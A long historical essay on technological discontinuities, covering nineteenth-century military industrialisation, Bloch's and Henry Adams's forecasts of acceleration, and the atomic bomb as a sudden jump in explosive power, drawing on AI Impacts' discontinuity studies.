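But Smil ranks inventions by judgement, whereas the definition of a discontinuity used here requires measuring a jump against an earlier rate of progress. An observer in 2005 also knew far more about the consequences of the electric motor than about those of recent inventions. In 1914 most American homes had no electricity and few factories had been rebuilt around it, so ordinary life changed well after the break in invention.

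If Smil is right, the largest break in technology happened more than a century ago. That fits badly with the idea that technical change has kept accelerating towards a singularity, but is fairly consistent with the economist Robert Gordon's argument that later inventions have done less for growth. Technical change would then have followed something closer to a logistic curve, with its fastest period over before the First World War.

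## Industrial warfare and Henry Adams's law of acceleration, 1860–1918

About 1.5 million men served in the German armies that defeated France in 1870–71, and about 13 million served in the German forces between 1914 and 1918. Steam and electricity had raised national output only gradually, but within one lifetime industry greatly increased the number of men a state could send to war and how long it could keep them there. Before 1914, the financier Ivan Bloch and the historian Henry Adams tried to calculate where such growth in power would lead.

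### Railways, guns and nitrogen

Before railways, armies usually took food from the country they crossed, so a very large army soon had to move on or starve. Trains could bring food and ammunition from hundreds of miles away. In 1870 the German states called up nearly 1.2 million men in 18 days and carried 462,000 of them to the French frontier by rail, while distant commanders kept in touch by telegraph.

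Beyond the last station, armies still relied on horses for transport. The military historian Martin van Creveld found that German troops in France in 1870 lived largely off the countryside, much as Napoleon's had. Slow transport beyond the railways later helped produce the deadlock of the trenches. Defenders could rush reserves to a threatened sector by train, but attackers who broke through had to walk, with horses dragging their guns and shells.

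Guns improved in range and then in rate of fire. Rifling, a set of spiral grooves in the barrel, spins a shell so that it flies farther and straighter. In 1870 Prussia's rifled steel guns, which crews loaded from the rear, outranged the French bronze ones. But each shot threw the whole gun backwards, so the crew had to aim it again. In the French 75-millimetre gun of 1897, oil and compressed air let the barrel slide back and return while the carriage stayed still, so a crew could fire 15 or more shells a minute. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 used the recoil to eject the empty cartridge and load the next one, and fired up to 600 rounds a minute.

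High explosives require nitric acid, which manufacturers made mainly from Chilean nitrate. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chile in 1914. Five years earlier, the chemist Fritz Haber had shown how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen needs a catalyst, a temperature of about 500°C and a pressure of about 200 atmospheres. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, made the reaction work on an industrial scale, and the first plant opened at Oppau in 1913 to produce fertiliser. From 1915 the company turned ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Germany had other sources of nitrogen, including coke ovens, but without synthetic ammonia it probably could not have fought for four years.

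British factories produced about half a million shells in the last five months of 1914, 6 million in 1915, 46 million in 1916, 76 million in 1917 and 67 million in 1918. From 1915 to 1917 output doubled every six or seven months, far faster than anything in the history of steam or electric power. Most of this increase came from moving workers and machines into an existing trade, so it is evidence of what a government can mobilise rather than how fast technology can improve.

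The usual estimates for Germany, rounded, allow a comparison of the two wars.

| German forces | 1870–71 | 1914–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilised at the start | 1.2 million | 3.8 million |
| Served during the war | 1.5 million | 13 million |
| Months of fighting | 6 | 51 |
| Shells fired | about 200 per gun in the whole war | about 1,000 per gun in the first six weeks |
| Military deaths | 45,000 | 2 million |

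Counting all armies, about 200,000 soldiers died in the war of 1870–71 and between 9 and 10 million in 1914–18. About 3 per cent of the Germans who served in the earlier war died, compared with 15 per cent in the later one. But the later war lasted more than eight times as long, so a soldier's monthly risk of dying did not clearly increase. This comparison is rough, because few men served through the whole of the First World War, but it suggests that the death toll rose mainly because the armies were larger and the war was longer.

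### Armies in the millions

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the average sizes for years when the countries were at war.

| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

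For three centuries armies grew roughly in line with population, and then the share of people under arms doubled. The average army grew 1.9-fold from the first of these four centuries to the second, 2.7-fold from the second to the third, and 5.7-fold from the third to the fourth, which implies doubling times of about 110, 70 and 40 years. These averages could be mistaken for hyperbolic growth because they don't show that armies shrank after about 1970. Onorato and colleagues attribute the decline partly to missiles and guided weapons, which let states deliver explosives with fewer men.

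To explain the rise, they compared each country's wartime armies before and after three dates. Armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign. Armies were no larger after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army by persuading citizens to fight for the nation. They were smaller again after 1970.

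The estimated increase of 2 million for 1859 is an average over 1859 to 1969, which includes both world wars, so it does not mean that armies suddenly grew by that much. The typical nineteenth-century army had fewer than half a million men. A break in 1914 might fit as well. If so, more than half a century passed between the first railway campaign and the largest armies, which is longer than the delay for electricity in American factories.

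A second test used the length of each country's railways, together with population, income and other influences. Countries with more track mobilised more men, and once the researchers had included railways and cruise missiles, the dates 1859 and 1970 no longer mattered much. Countries that wanted large armies might have built more railways, but Onorato and colleagues cite the economist Dan Bogart's finding that governments expecting war tended to take over railways but not, with a few exceptions, to lay more track. They also found signs that nationalism and railways reinforced each other, so the Revolution may have supplied a motive that armies could use fully only after they had trains.

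### Whether war has become deadlier

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined over the long run. He measured deaths as a share of the world's population at the time. By that measure, the First World War was less deadly than the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. He also noted that no great powers had fought each other directly for decades. But his figures for wars in the distant past are weak. The largest, for an eighth-century rebellion in China, depends on a fall in census totals that occurred partly because the government lost control over its provinces.

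Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb objected in 2016 that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so an average over a quiet period reveals little. They estimated that wars killing more than 10 million people have occurred more than a century apart on average, at irregular intervals. If such wars occur at random once every 100 years on average, a gap of 70 years or more will happen by chance about half the time. The decades since 1945 are therefore too few to prove a decline.

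In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no lasting decline in how often states resorted to force until the end of the Cold War, and no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start.

Cirillo, Taleb and Braumoeller are more convincing about trends since 1945, but their results don't show that war is becoming deadlier either. A single war can kill more people than a century of smaller ones, so deaths are nearly useless for measuring whether military technology is accelerating. The growth of armies and shell output is a much clearer measure.

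### Ivan Bloch's forecast

Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. He argued that magazine rifles and quick-firing artillery had given defenders an overwhelming advantage. According to a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers crossing the last 300 yards, leaving 64 to face them. He thought attackers needed to outnumber defenders by at least eight to one.

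Bloch therefore predicted that both sides would dig in and fight "a great war of entrenchments" (quoted in Slippery Elm's *blàr anam*), with neither army able to strike a decisive blow. He expected the war to strain food supplies and public finances until nations went bankrupt and society broke down. As a remedy, he proposed arms control and an international court, according to 1914-1918-online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014).

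Bloch's English editor, W. T. Stead, called the abridged version *Is War Now Impossible?*, a title that has made Bloch look more foolish than he was. As The Spectator explained in November 1899, by "impossible" Bloch meant that the losses in a war between great powers would far exceed anything anyone could gain, and that rulers who understood this would not start one.

Bloch was largely right about the fighting. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the Swiss border to the sea, and the lines moved little for more than three years. In January 1916 the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that Bloch was the prophet who emerged from the war with the most honour (republished in The Saturday Evening Post's *H.G. Wells’ Predictions of War*). Bloch also expected political collapse, and by the end of 1918 revolution or defeat had brought down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies.

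Bloch was wrong to think that the cost of war would deter governments, as History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* points out. He also underestimated how long they could keep fighting by taking control of factories, shipping and labour, borrowing heavily and printing money. He expected Russia to last longest because it grew its own food, but it was the first great power to collapse. The deadlock was not permanent either. In 1918 armies on both sides broke through trench lines with better artillery methods and, on the Allied side, large numbers of tanks.

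Bloch's success is evidence against a prediction horizon, a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen. He worked out the shape of the First World War 16 years before it began, from the range and rate of fire of weapons already in service. Many generals had access to the same evidence and more. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 they saw infantry capture trenches at terrible cost, and some concluded that attacks could succeed if the men were brave enough. Their failure to foresee a long war was an error of judgement, so it doesn't show that such a war was unforeseeable.

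### Henry Adams and the doubling of power

Henry Adams, the grandson and great-grandson of American presidents, was 24 and working for his father, the American minister in London, when news arrived that an ironclad had destroyed wooden warships in Virginia. In a letter to his brother Charles, which Today in Science History's *Power Of Invention Quotes* dates to 11 April 1862, he wrote that Britain's entire wooden navy had turned out to be useless. As quoted in American Heritage's *Henry Adams’ Prophecy* (2024), he went on to predict that machines would outgrow human control "before many centuries more", and that someday the human race might "commit suicide by blowing up the world".

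Adams gave no mechanism and no date, though people often quote this passage as a prophecy of nuclear weapons. In the same letter he imagined changing the Earth's rotation so that every region would receive its share of heat and light. The letter is good evidence that one new weapon could make an educated observer fear for the species, but not that he had seen a trend.

He started looking for one much later. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 he spent hours among the dynamos, and in November he wrote to his friend John Hay that "the fellow who gets to 1930 will wish he hadn't." In *History, Science, and Metaphor*, Hatch looked through popular American magazines from 1893 and 1900 to see whether others shared Adams's alarm, and found that most articles instead treated electricity as another useful step in progress.

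Adams's main attempt at measurement is *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), chapter 34 of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Power grew faster than coal output because, by his reckoning, a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A steamer crossing the Atlantic in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought close enough.

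Adams admitted that he had no statistics from before 1820. He suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and, for convenience, assumed a uniform rate back to 1400. His law of acceleration therefore rests on about 60 years of coal figures, which he extended backwards by guesswork.

Adams compared the human mind to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun at increasing speed, swung round it in intense heat and flew off again unharmed. He thought the mind might pass through a violent change into a new equilibrium, or break up like a meteor in the atmosphere. He also considered an explosive, which soon spends its force, and a plant, which stops growing at a certain size. These images imply different futures, and he could not determine from the coal figures which one to choose.

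Adams took his examples of danger from the streets of Paris, where he half expected to meet a runaway motor car or an anarchist's bomb. At the present rate of progress, he wrote, "these bombs would double in force and number every ten years," though he gave no figures for bombs. He predicted that Americans living in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in ways nobody in 1900 could imagine, so an older generation could hardly hope to educate them. This is a clear statement of the prediction horizon, applied to education.

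### Coal before and after 1910

Vaclav Smil's estimates of world energy use provide a check. They give the energy in the coal itself, in exajoules. One exajoule is roughly the energy in 34 million tonnes of good coal.

| Year | World coal, exajoules | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 1.3 | – |
| 1870 | 5.9 | 14 years |
| 1900 | 20.6 | 17 years |
| 1910 | 31.2 | 17 years |
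| 1920 | 35.4 | 54 years |
| 1950 | 45.4 | 84 years |

Adams's estimate was good for the years he measured. Coal use grew 16-fold between 1840 and 1900, and if each ton also yielded four times as much power, the total grew 64-fold, or six doublings in 60 years. With a threefold gain in efficiency, the doubling time is just under 11 years. But this applies only to coal burned in engines. People also burned much of it in stoves and ironworks, and most of the world's energy in 1840 came from wood and other plant fuel. Total world energy use, including these, grew by only about two-thirds in the same 60 years.

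Adams was less careful when he claimed that the forces at society's command had grown a thousandfold since 1800, which would require ten doublings in a century. His own rates, eight doublings since 1820 and slower growth before then, imply an increase of about 450-fold. On Smil's figures, coal use grew nearly 60-fold over the century. Even if every ton went into engines that had become six times as efficient, the increase would be about 350-fold.

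The ten-year doubling stopped soon after Adams wrote. Coal use grew by only 14 per cent between 1910 and 1920, a decade that included the war, and did not return to its old pace afterwards. Oil, gas and water power made up some of the difference, but total energy use increased only about tenfold between 1900 and 2000. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied it by 1,024, and improvements in efficiency could not explain so large a gap.

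Steamships followed a similar course. The *Great Western* of 1838 had about 750 horsepower and the *Mauretania* of 1907 about 70,000, so power doubled roughly every ten and a half years. The *United States*, the fastest liner ever built, had about 240,000 in 1952. Extrapolating Adams's rule from his figure of 30,000 horsepower for 1905 gives nearly 800,000 for 1952.

None of this was hyperbolic growth. Before 1910 the doubling times for coal did not shorten, and afterwards they became much longer.

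### The rule of phase

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams replaced steady doubling with a much more drastic scheme. The American physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out how many phases of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can exist together. Adams proposed that human thought also passes abruptly from one phase to another as it accelerates. He assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the phase before, and that the length of each phase was the square root of the previous phase's length.

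1. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900, so it lasted 300 years.
2. The preceding Religious Phase would have lasted 300², or 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, or 17.3. Adams rounded this to about 17½ and ended it in 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase, in which people would think in terms of pure mathematics, would last √17.5 years, or 4.2. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

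The calculation is correct, but the result depends on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams offered other possibilities. He wrote that mechanical ideas had reached their greatest authority around 1870, and also that a physicist might want to wait another 50 or 100 years before declaring the phase over.

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
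| 1600–1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1600–1950 | 1968 | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 2020 | 2024 |

Adams gave the last date as "about 2025". He called the effect of the extra century negligible, but while it barely changes the length of the final phase, it changes the date considerably. If he had chosen 1870, his calculation would have put the limit of thought 19 years before he wrote the essay.

The square root also makes the predicted date depend on the unit of time, so the rule can't be a law of nature. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The next phase then lasts less than eight months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905. With centuries as the unit, the Electric Phase lasts √3 centuries, or 173 years, and thought reaches its limit in 2204.

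The sequence also does not lead to a singularity. Continuing to take square roots gives phases of 300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and so on. The phases shrink towards one year, not zero, so the series never converges on a final date. Adams reached 1921 only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase, having no further kind of thought to name.

Gibbs's rule is no help. For a mixture of C substances in P phases, the number of conditions one can vary freely, such as temperature and pressure, is:

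F = C − P + 2

For pure water, C is 1. When ice, water and steam are all present, P is 3 and F is 0, so the three can coexist at only one temperature and pressure. The equation has no term for time or acceleration. As Hatch explains, Adams took from it mainly the idea that changes of phase are sudden.

Whether thought reached its limit in 1921 is hard to judge, because Adams did not say how anyone would recognise that limit. He allowed that society might settle into a long stationary period, or that it might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". The statistician Cosma Shalizi has since argued, without using Adams's square roots, that the singularity took place and was over by 1918. Albert Einstein's work of 1905 had already made the ether unnecessary, and physics continued to advance after the supposed limit, with quantum mechanics arriving in 1925.

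### The dispute over Adams's physics

The standard criticism comes from William Jordy's *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952). Its main target was Adams's next essay, *A Letter to American Teachers of History* (1910), which applied the second law of thermodynamics to society. According to that law, heat flows spontaneously only from hotter bodies to colder ones, so the energy available for work gradually decreases. Adams took rising rates of suicide and insanity as signs that civilisation was losing energy too. Jordy concluded that Adams had distorted and oversimplified the physics because he craved a single fixed scheme for history.

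Burich defends Adams in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*. By the 1890s, physicists such as James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had explained the second law through the statistics of enormous numbers of molecules, which meant that the law was overwhelmingly probable but not certain. Adams read a lot about this debate and underlined passages about it in the books he owned. Burich argues that he used the law as a riddle, to attack the belief that history follows a fixed course. Hatch disagrees and holds that Adams did think mechanical laws governed history.

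Burich makes a good case that Adams knew more physics than Jordy allowed, but that does not make the second law of thermodynamics apply to society. Under that law, usable energy runs down in a closed system, whereas the Earth receives fresh energy from the sun every day. If Burich is right that Adams did not believe history obeyed a fixed law, then the dates Adams gave in 1909 have little value as a forecast, and 1921 was part of a provocation. Adams did present the calculation as a supposition, and he left it to physicists to find the right formula.

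Adams's argument is strongest on coal. He pointed out in 1904 that for fifty years educated people, following John Stuart Mill, had expected growth to level off, and it had not. He concluded that a law of acceleration would not relax "to suit the convenience of man". The expected slowdown in coal came within about ten years of his essay.

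## The atomic bomb as a sudden jump in technology, 1933–1952

The plutonium bomb of 1945 released about 2,500 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive before it. Chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the reaction behind it, less than seven years earlier. Steam and electricity took decades to show up in national economic figures, but the United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. The bomb is the clearest discontinuity in this history, though the jump is enormous in energy per kilogram and hard to find in cost or in the damage from a single raid.

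### Atomic energy before fission

Physicists knew that atoms held vast energy long before anyone could release it at will. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, calculated that radioactive change gives off at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much.

H. G. Wells took the idea from Soddy for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In it, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities by hand during a world war in the 1950s. Wells foresaw the source of the energy and roughly how people would use it, but not the chain reaction. His bombs smoulder and erupt for weeks instead of exploding in an instant.

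In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the day was "talking moonshine", as quoted in *The Nuclear Age Begins*. He was right about the method he had in mind, which was firing protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron threw out two, those two could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would grow on its own. Szilard patented the idea and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret (Toby Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). But he did not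 know which element would work. On 21 December 1938, after years of failed experiments, he wrote to the Navy that it might as well drop the patent.

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons had turned some of their uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, which they called fission. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested the correct explanation, also in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

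In the six years before fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Afterwards, as Ord recounts, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. By 29 April 1939 the *New York Times* was discussing the possibility of huge fission explosions. These developments depended on one laboratory result, and nobody could have predicted when it would come. If Fermi had understood his own experiment, governments might have started work on a bomb in the mid-1930s.

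### The threshold

A uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, about 2.5 on average. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or end up in atoms that do not split. What happens next depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

further fissions per fission = neutrons released × share of neutrons that cause another fission

When fission releases an average of 2.5 neutrons, each fission causes more than one other if over 40 per cent of those neutrons split another nucleus. In a chain reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions, the 80th generation has fewer than one if each fission causes 0.9 others, and about 2 million if each causes 1.1.

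Neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium but cause fissions throughout its volume. Doubling the radius of a ball gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so a larger ball loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount at which each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. A bomb keeps its material below this threshold until it is fired. In the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, a charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. In the plutonium bomb, shaped explosives squeezed a single ball until it was dense enough to cross the threshold.

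In the textbook case, each fission causes two more and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, so eighty doublings take 0.8 microseconds. The last generation contains 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, fissions, which use up a little under half a kilogram of uranium. All the earlier generations together use up about the same amount. Some 99.9 per cent of the energy is released in the last ten generations, which take only a tenth of a microsecond. The heat then drives the atoms apart and stops the reaction.

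Crossing the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction need not cause an explosion. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside. Each fission caused about 1.0006 others, and the power doubled roughly every two minutes, which gave the operators ample time to push in a control rod. The power rose this slowly because a little under 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds late, and the reactor could not keep going without them.

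### What the scientists expected, and what the bomb cost

Early estimates of the amount of uranium in a bomb were wrong by enormous factors, first in one direction and then in the other.

| | Uranium | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 with a layer to reflect neutrons | – |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | about a pound | about 1,000 tons of dynamite |
| British MAUD committee, July 1941 | 10 kg | 3,600 tons of TNT |
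| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | 64 kg, four-fifths of it uranium-235 | about 13,000 tons of TNT |

The estimate fell so far in 1940 because Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, considered fission by fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. This isotope makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and fast neutrons split it before the heat can scatter the atoms. Their estimate of the critical mass was far too low, as *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) confirms, but their analysis was fundamentally sound.

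Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, also warned that wind would carry deadly radioactivity for miles, that the bomb could probably not be used without killing many civilians, and that no shelter would be effective on a large scale. The best defence they could suggest was the threat to reply with a similar bomb. They were too hopeful about production, thinking that separating enough uranium-235 might take only several months in the best case.

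Early estimates of the bomb's cost were poor. Niels Bohr overestimated it, saying in 1939 that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. The MAUD committee, which advised the British government, underestimated it. The committee put the cost of a plant for ten bombs a year at $20 million, but Ord estimates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much.

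The United States spent $15 million on the atomic bomb in the three years before September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The total came to $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. At its peak in 1944 the programme took 0.4 per cent of national output, and its total cost equalled nine days of American war spending. The project employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, but because turnover was high, around 500,000 worked on it at some point. Some 60 per cent of the money went to the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which mainly separated uranium-235, and only about 8 per cent went to scientific work.

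The interval between discovery and weapon was therefore short partly because of money and war. All five major powers Ord examines tried to build a bomb, but only the United States finished one before the fighting ended. German scientists rejected graphite for their reactors because of a faulty measurement, and the American programme overlooked fast neutrons for two years until the British explained them.

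### Seven thousand years of progress

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of its own mass. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by a research group that looks for patterns in the history of technology, uses this factor to measure the jump. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

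1. Gunpowder, from about the year 800, has a factor of around 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before 1945, has a factor of about 1.8. That is 1.85 doublings in some 1,140 years, or one every 620 years.
2. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had a factor of about 4,500. It was 2,500 times better than hexanitrobenzene, which takes 11.3 doublings.
3. At 620 years each, 11.3 doublings would have taken about 7,000 years.

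In an earlier version that gave 6,000 years, Katja Grace (2015), a founder of the group, used tree stumps to illustrate the change. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little more than three in the 1930s and about 9,000 a decade later.

The data come from an online timeline and a Wikipedia table, and they leave out many improvements between gunpowder and 1942. The missing entries matter little, because every chemical explosive falls within a narrow range. Without the gunpowder figure, AI Impacts still finds a jump of more than 3,000 years. The shape of the trend matters much more, since the same jump would equal about 4 million years if the factor had been rising in a straight line instead of by a constant percentage.

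The comparison also uses the weight of the whole atomic bomb, including its casing, but only the weight of the explosive for the chemical entries. The Nagasaki bomb weighed over four and a half tonnes and contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Counting only the plutonium gives a factor of about 3.4 million and a jump of nearly 13,000 years. The number of years is therefore rather arbitrary, but it is in the thousands in all of these versions.

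### Why the jump was so large

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argued that the sudden jump in explosives came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength. The chain reaction explains why a lump of uranium goes abruptly from harmless to explosive once it passes a threshold, but not why the technology jumped. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, and they were not thousands of times better than their predecessors.

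Grace also considered whether the need for a critical mass had prevented people from making weak nuclear explosives first and improving them gradually. Even if people had started with weak explosives, all the improvement would have happened in the seven years after the discovery of fission, at a rate of roughly a thousand years of earlier progress per year. The critical mass can therefore explain only a tiny part of the discontinuity. Her immediate aim was to challenge the use of the chain reaction as an analogy for artificial intelligence.

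Complete fission of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as exploding TNT. A TNT molecule weighs almost the same as a uranium-235 nucleus, but the molecule releases about 10 electronvolts (a unit of energy used at the atomic scale) when it explodes, while the nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. Meitner and Frisch arrived at the figure of 200 million within days of hearing about Hahn's result.

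This suggests an objection to measuring the jump in years. Nobody who understood the physics would have used a trend line through gunpowder, TNT and hexanitrobenzene, which could never have predicted the bomb. Measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy a nuclear explosive might release, and Rutherford and Soddy knew the rough scale of this energy in 1903.

The reply is correct about the size of the jump, but it does not show when a bomb would be built, or even whether one was possible. Nothing known in 1933 showed that any element would split and release enough spare neutrons to keep the reaction going. So the bomb is weak evidence for a prediction horizon. People who extended the old trend would have missed it completely, but a novelist who had read the physics described it in outline 31 years in advance.

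### The hydrogen bomb

Progress stayed fast for some years after the jump. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb on a Pacific atoll. A fission bomb compressed and heated a tank of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers could use as much as they liked. The explosion equalled 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times the Nagasaki bomb.

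The device weighed about 74 tonnes, so its relative effectiveness factor was around 140,000. The factor had doubled five times in just over seven years. By 1960, according to Grace's figures, the highest factor had reached 5 million, so it had doubled about every 18 months for 15 years.

The steep rise in energy per kilogram then stopped. No publicly known weapon has beaten the record set by an American bomb in 1960. Even fuel that fused completely, with no casing, would release only ten or fifteen times as much energy per kilogram, a limit set by the same physics that made the jump possible.

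### Cost per ton of TNT

AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of an explosion. Governments care about that cost as well as energy per kilogram, which matters a good deal to an air force.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 5,600 |
| TNT | 10,500 |
| One more early plutonium bomb | 16,800 |
| Average of the nine atomic bombs built by 1946 | 111,000 |
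| American weapons planned in 2013 | 400 |

The average includes the cost of developing the bomb and building the factories, while the $16,800 figure covers only the cost of another bomb once the factories existed.

These data are poor. The price of $25 million for a single bomb, in dollars of the time, comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what the bomb had cost. Ord estimates the operating cost of each uranium bomb at $97 million. Adjusted for inflation in the same way, that is about $100,000 per ton of TNT for the Hiroshima explosion, six times the figure for plutonium.

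AI Impacts takes its prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate from a 1918 congressional hearing but adjusts them for inflation as if they dated from 1920. Overall prices rose by about a third between those years, so the correct figure for TNT is nearer $14,000. Prices from the last year of the First World War may also be a bad guide to prices in 1945.

The comparison is also between a complete atomic bomb and loose explosive. If TNT made up half the cost of an ordinary bomb, that bomb would cost $21,000 to $28,000 per ton, more than the plutonium one. The evidence rules out a jump in cost comparable to the 2,500-fold jump in energy, but it is not enough to determine whether the first bombs were somewhat cheaper than TNT or several times more expensive. The comparison also leaves out the cost of aircraft and crews, where the atomic bomb saved the most.

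### Tokyo and Hiroshima

On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers set fire to Tokyo and left over a million people homeless. *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (Searle 2002) calls the raid the most destructive in the history of air war. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a report by the government's United States Strategic Bombing Survey, compares it with the atomic attacks.

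| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 279 | 1 | 1 | 173 |
| Bombs | 1,667 tons | 1 atomic | 1 atomic | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 83,600 | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 1,850 |

Measured by the destruction from a single attack, the atomic bomb was not a jump. The fire raid on Tokyo destroyed more than three times the area that the bomb destroyed in Hiroshima and, on these figures, killed slightly more people. Later counts for Hiroshima are higher. Ord gives 140,000 deaths by the end of 1945, about 40 per cent of the people in the city, while the Tokyo raid killed less than 2 per cent of Tokyo's population.

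The March raid is also an extreme case. *Perdition*, a study of the Tokyo raid of 13–14 April, reports that 327 bombers burned 11.4 square miles and killed 2,459 people. Hiroshima was about 40 times as deadly as the average raid in the table.

The bomb most clearly changed how much a single aircraft could destroy. The bombers over Tokyo in March destroyed an average of about 0.06 square miles each, and the one that bombed Hiroshima destroyed over 80 times as much. The survey estimated that it would have taken 210 bombers with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to match it.

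All these ratios are far below 2,500 because a large explosion wastes most of its energy on nearby things that a smaller one would also have destroyed. Blast spreads in three dimensions, so eight times the energy doubles the radius of damage and multiplies the area by only four. The survey estimated that the Nagasaki bomb, with at least 2,000 times the energy of a hypothetical ten-ton bomb, damaged brick buildings over 225 times the area. Many small fires, by contrast, draw energy from the city as it burns.

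The survey found that survivors at first knew only that there had been a tremendous explosion, and that even the Japanese government knew nothing of the new principle behind the weapon until President Truman announced it.

### How common such jumps have been

The study of explosives is part of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and her colleagues extended until 2020. They examined 38 trends and counted every advance that came at least ten years earlier than the previous rate of progress implied.

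The researchers found 88 discontinuities from 63 events. In 39 cases the jump was at least 100 years. Many of these came from patchy data, so the researchers judged which jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend. Ten events produced jumps of at least a century that passed this test.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
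| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
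| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
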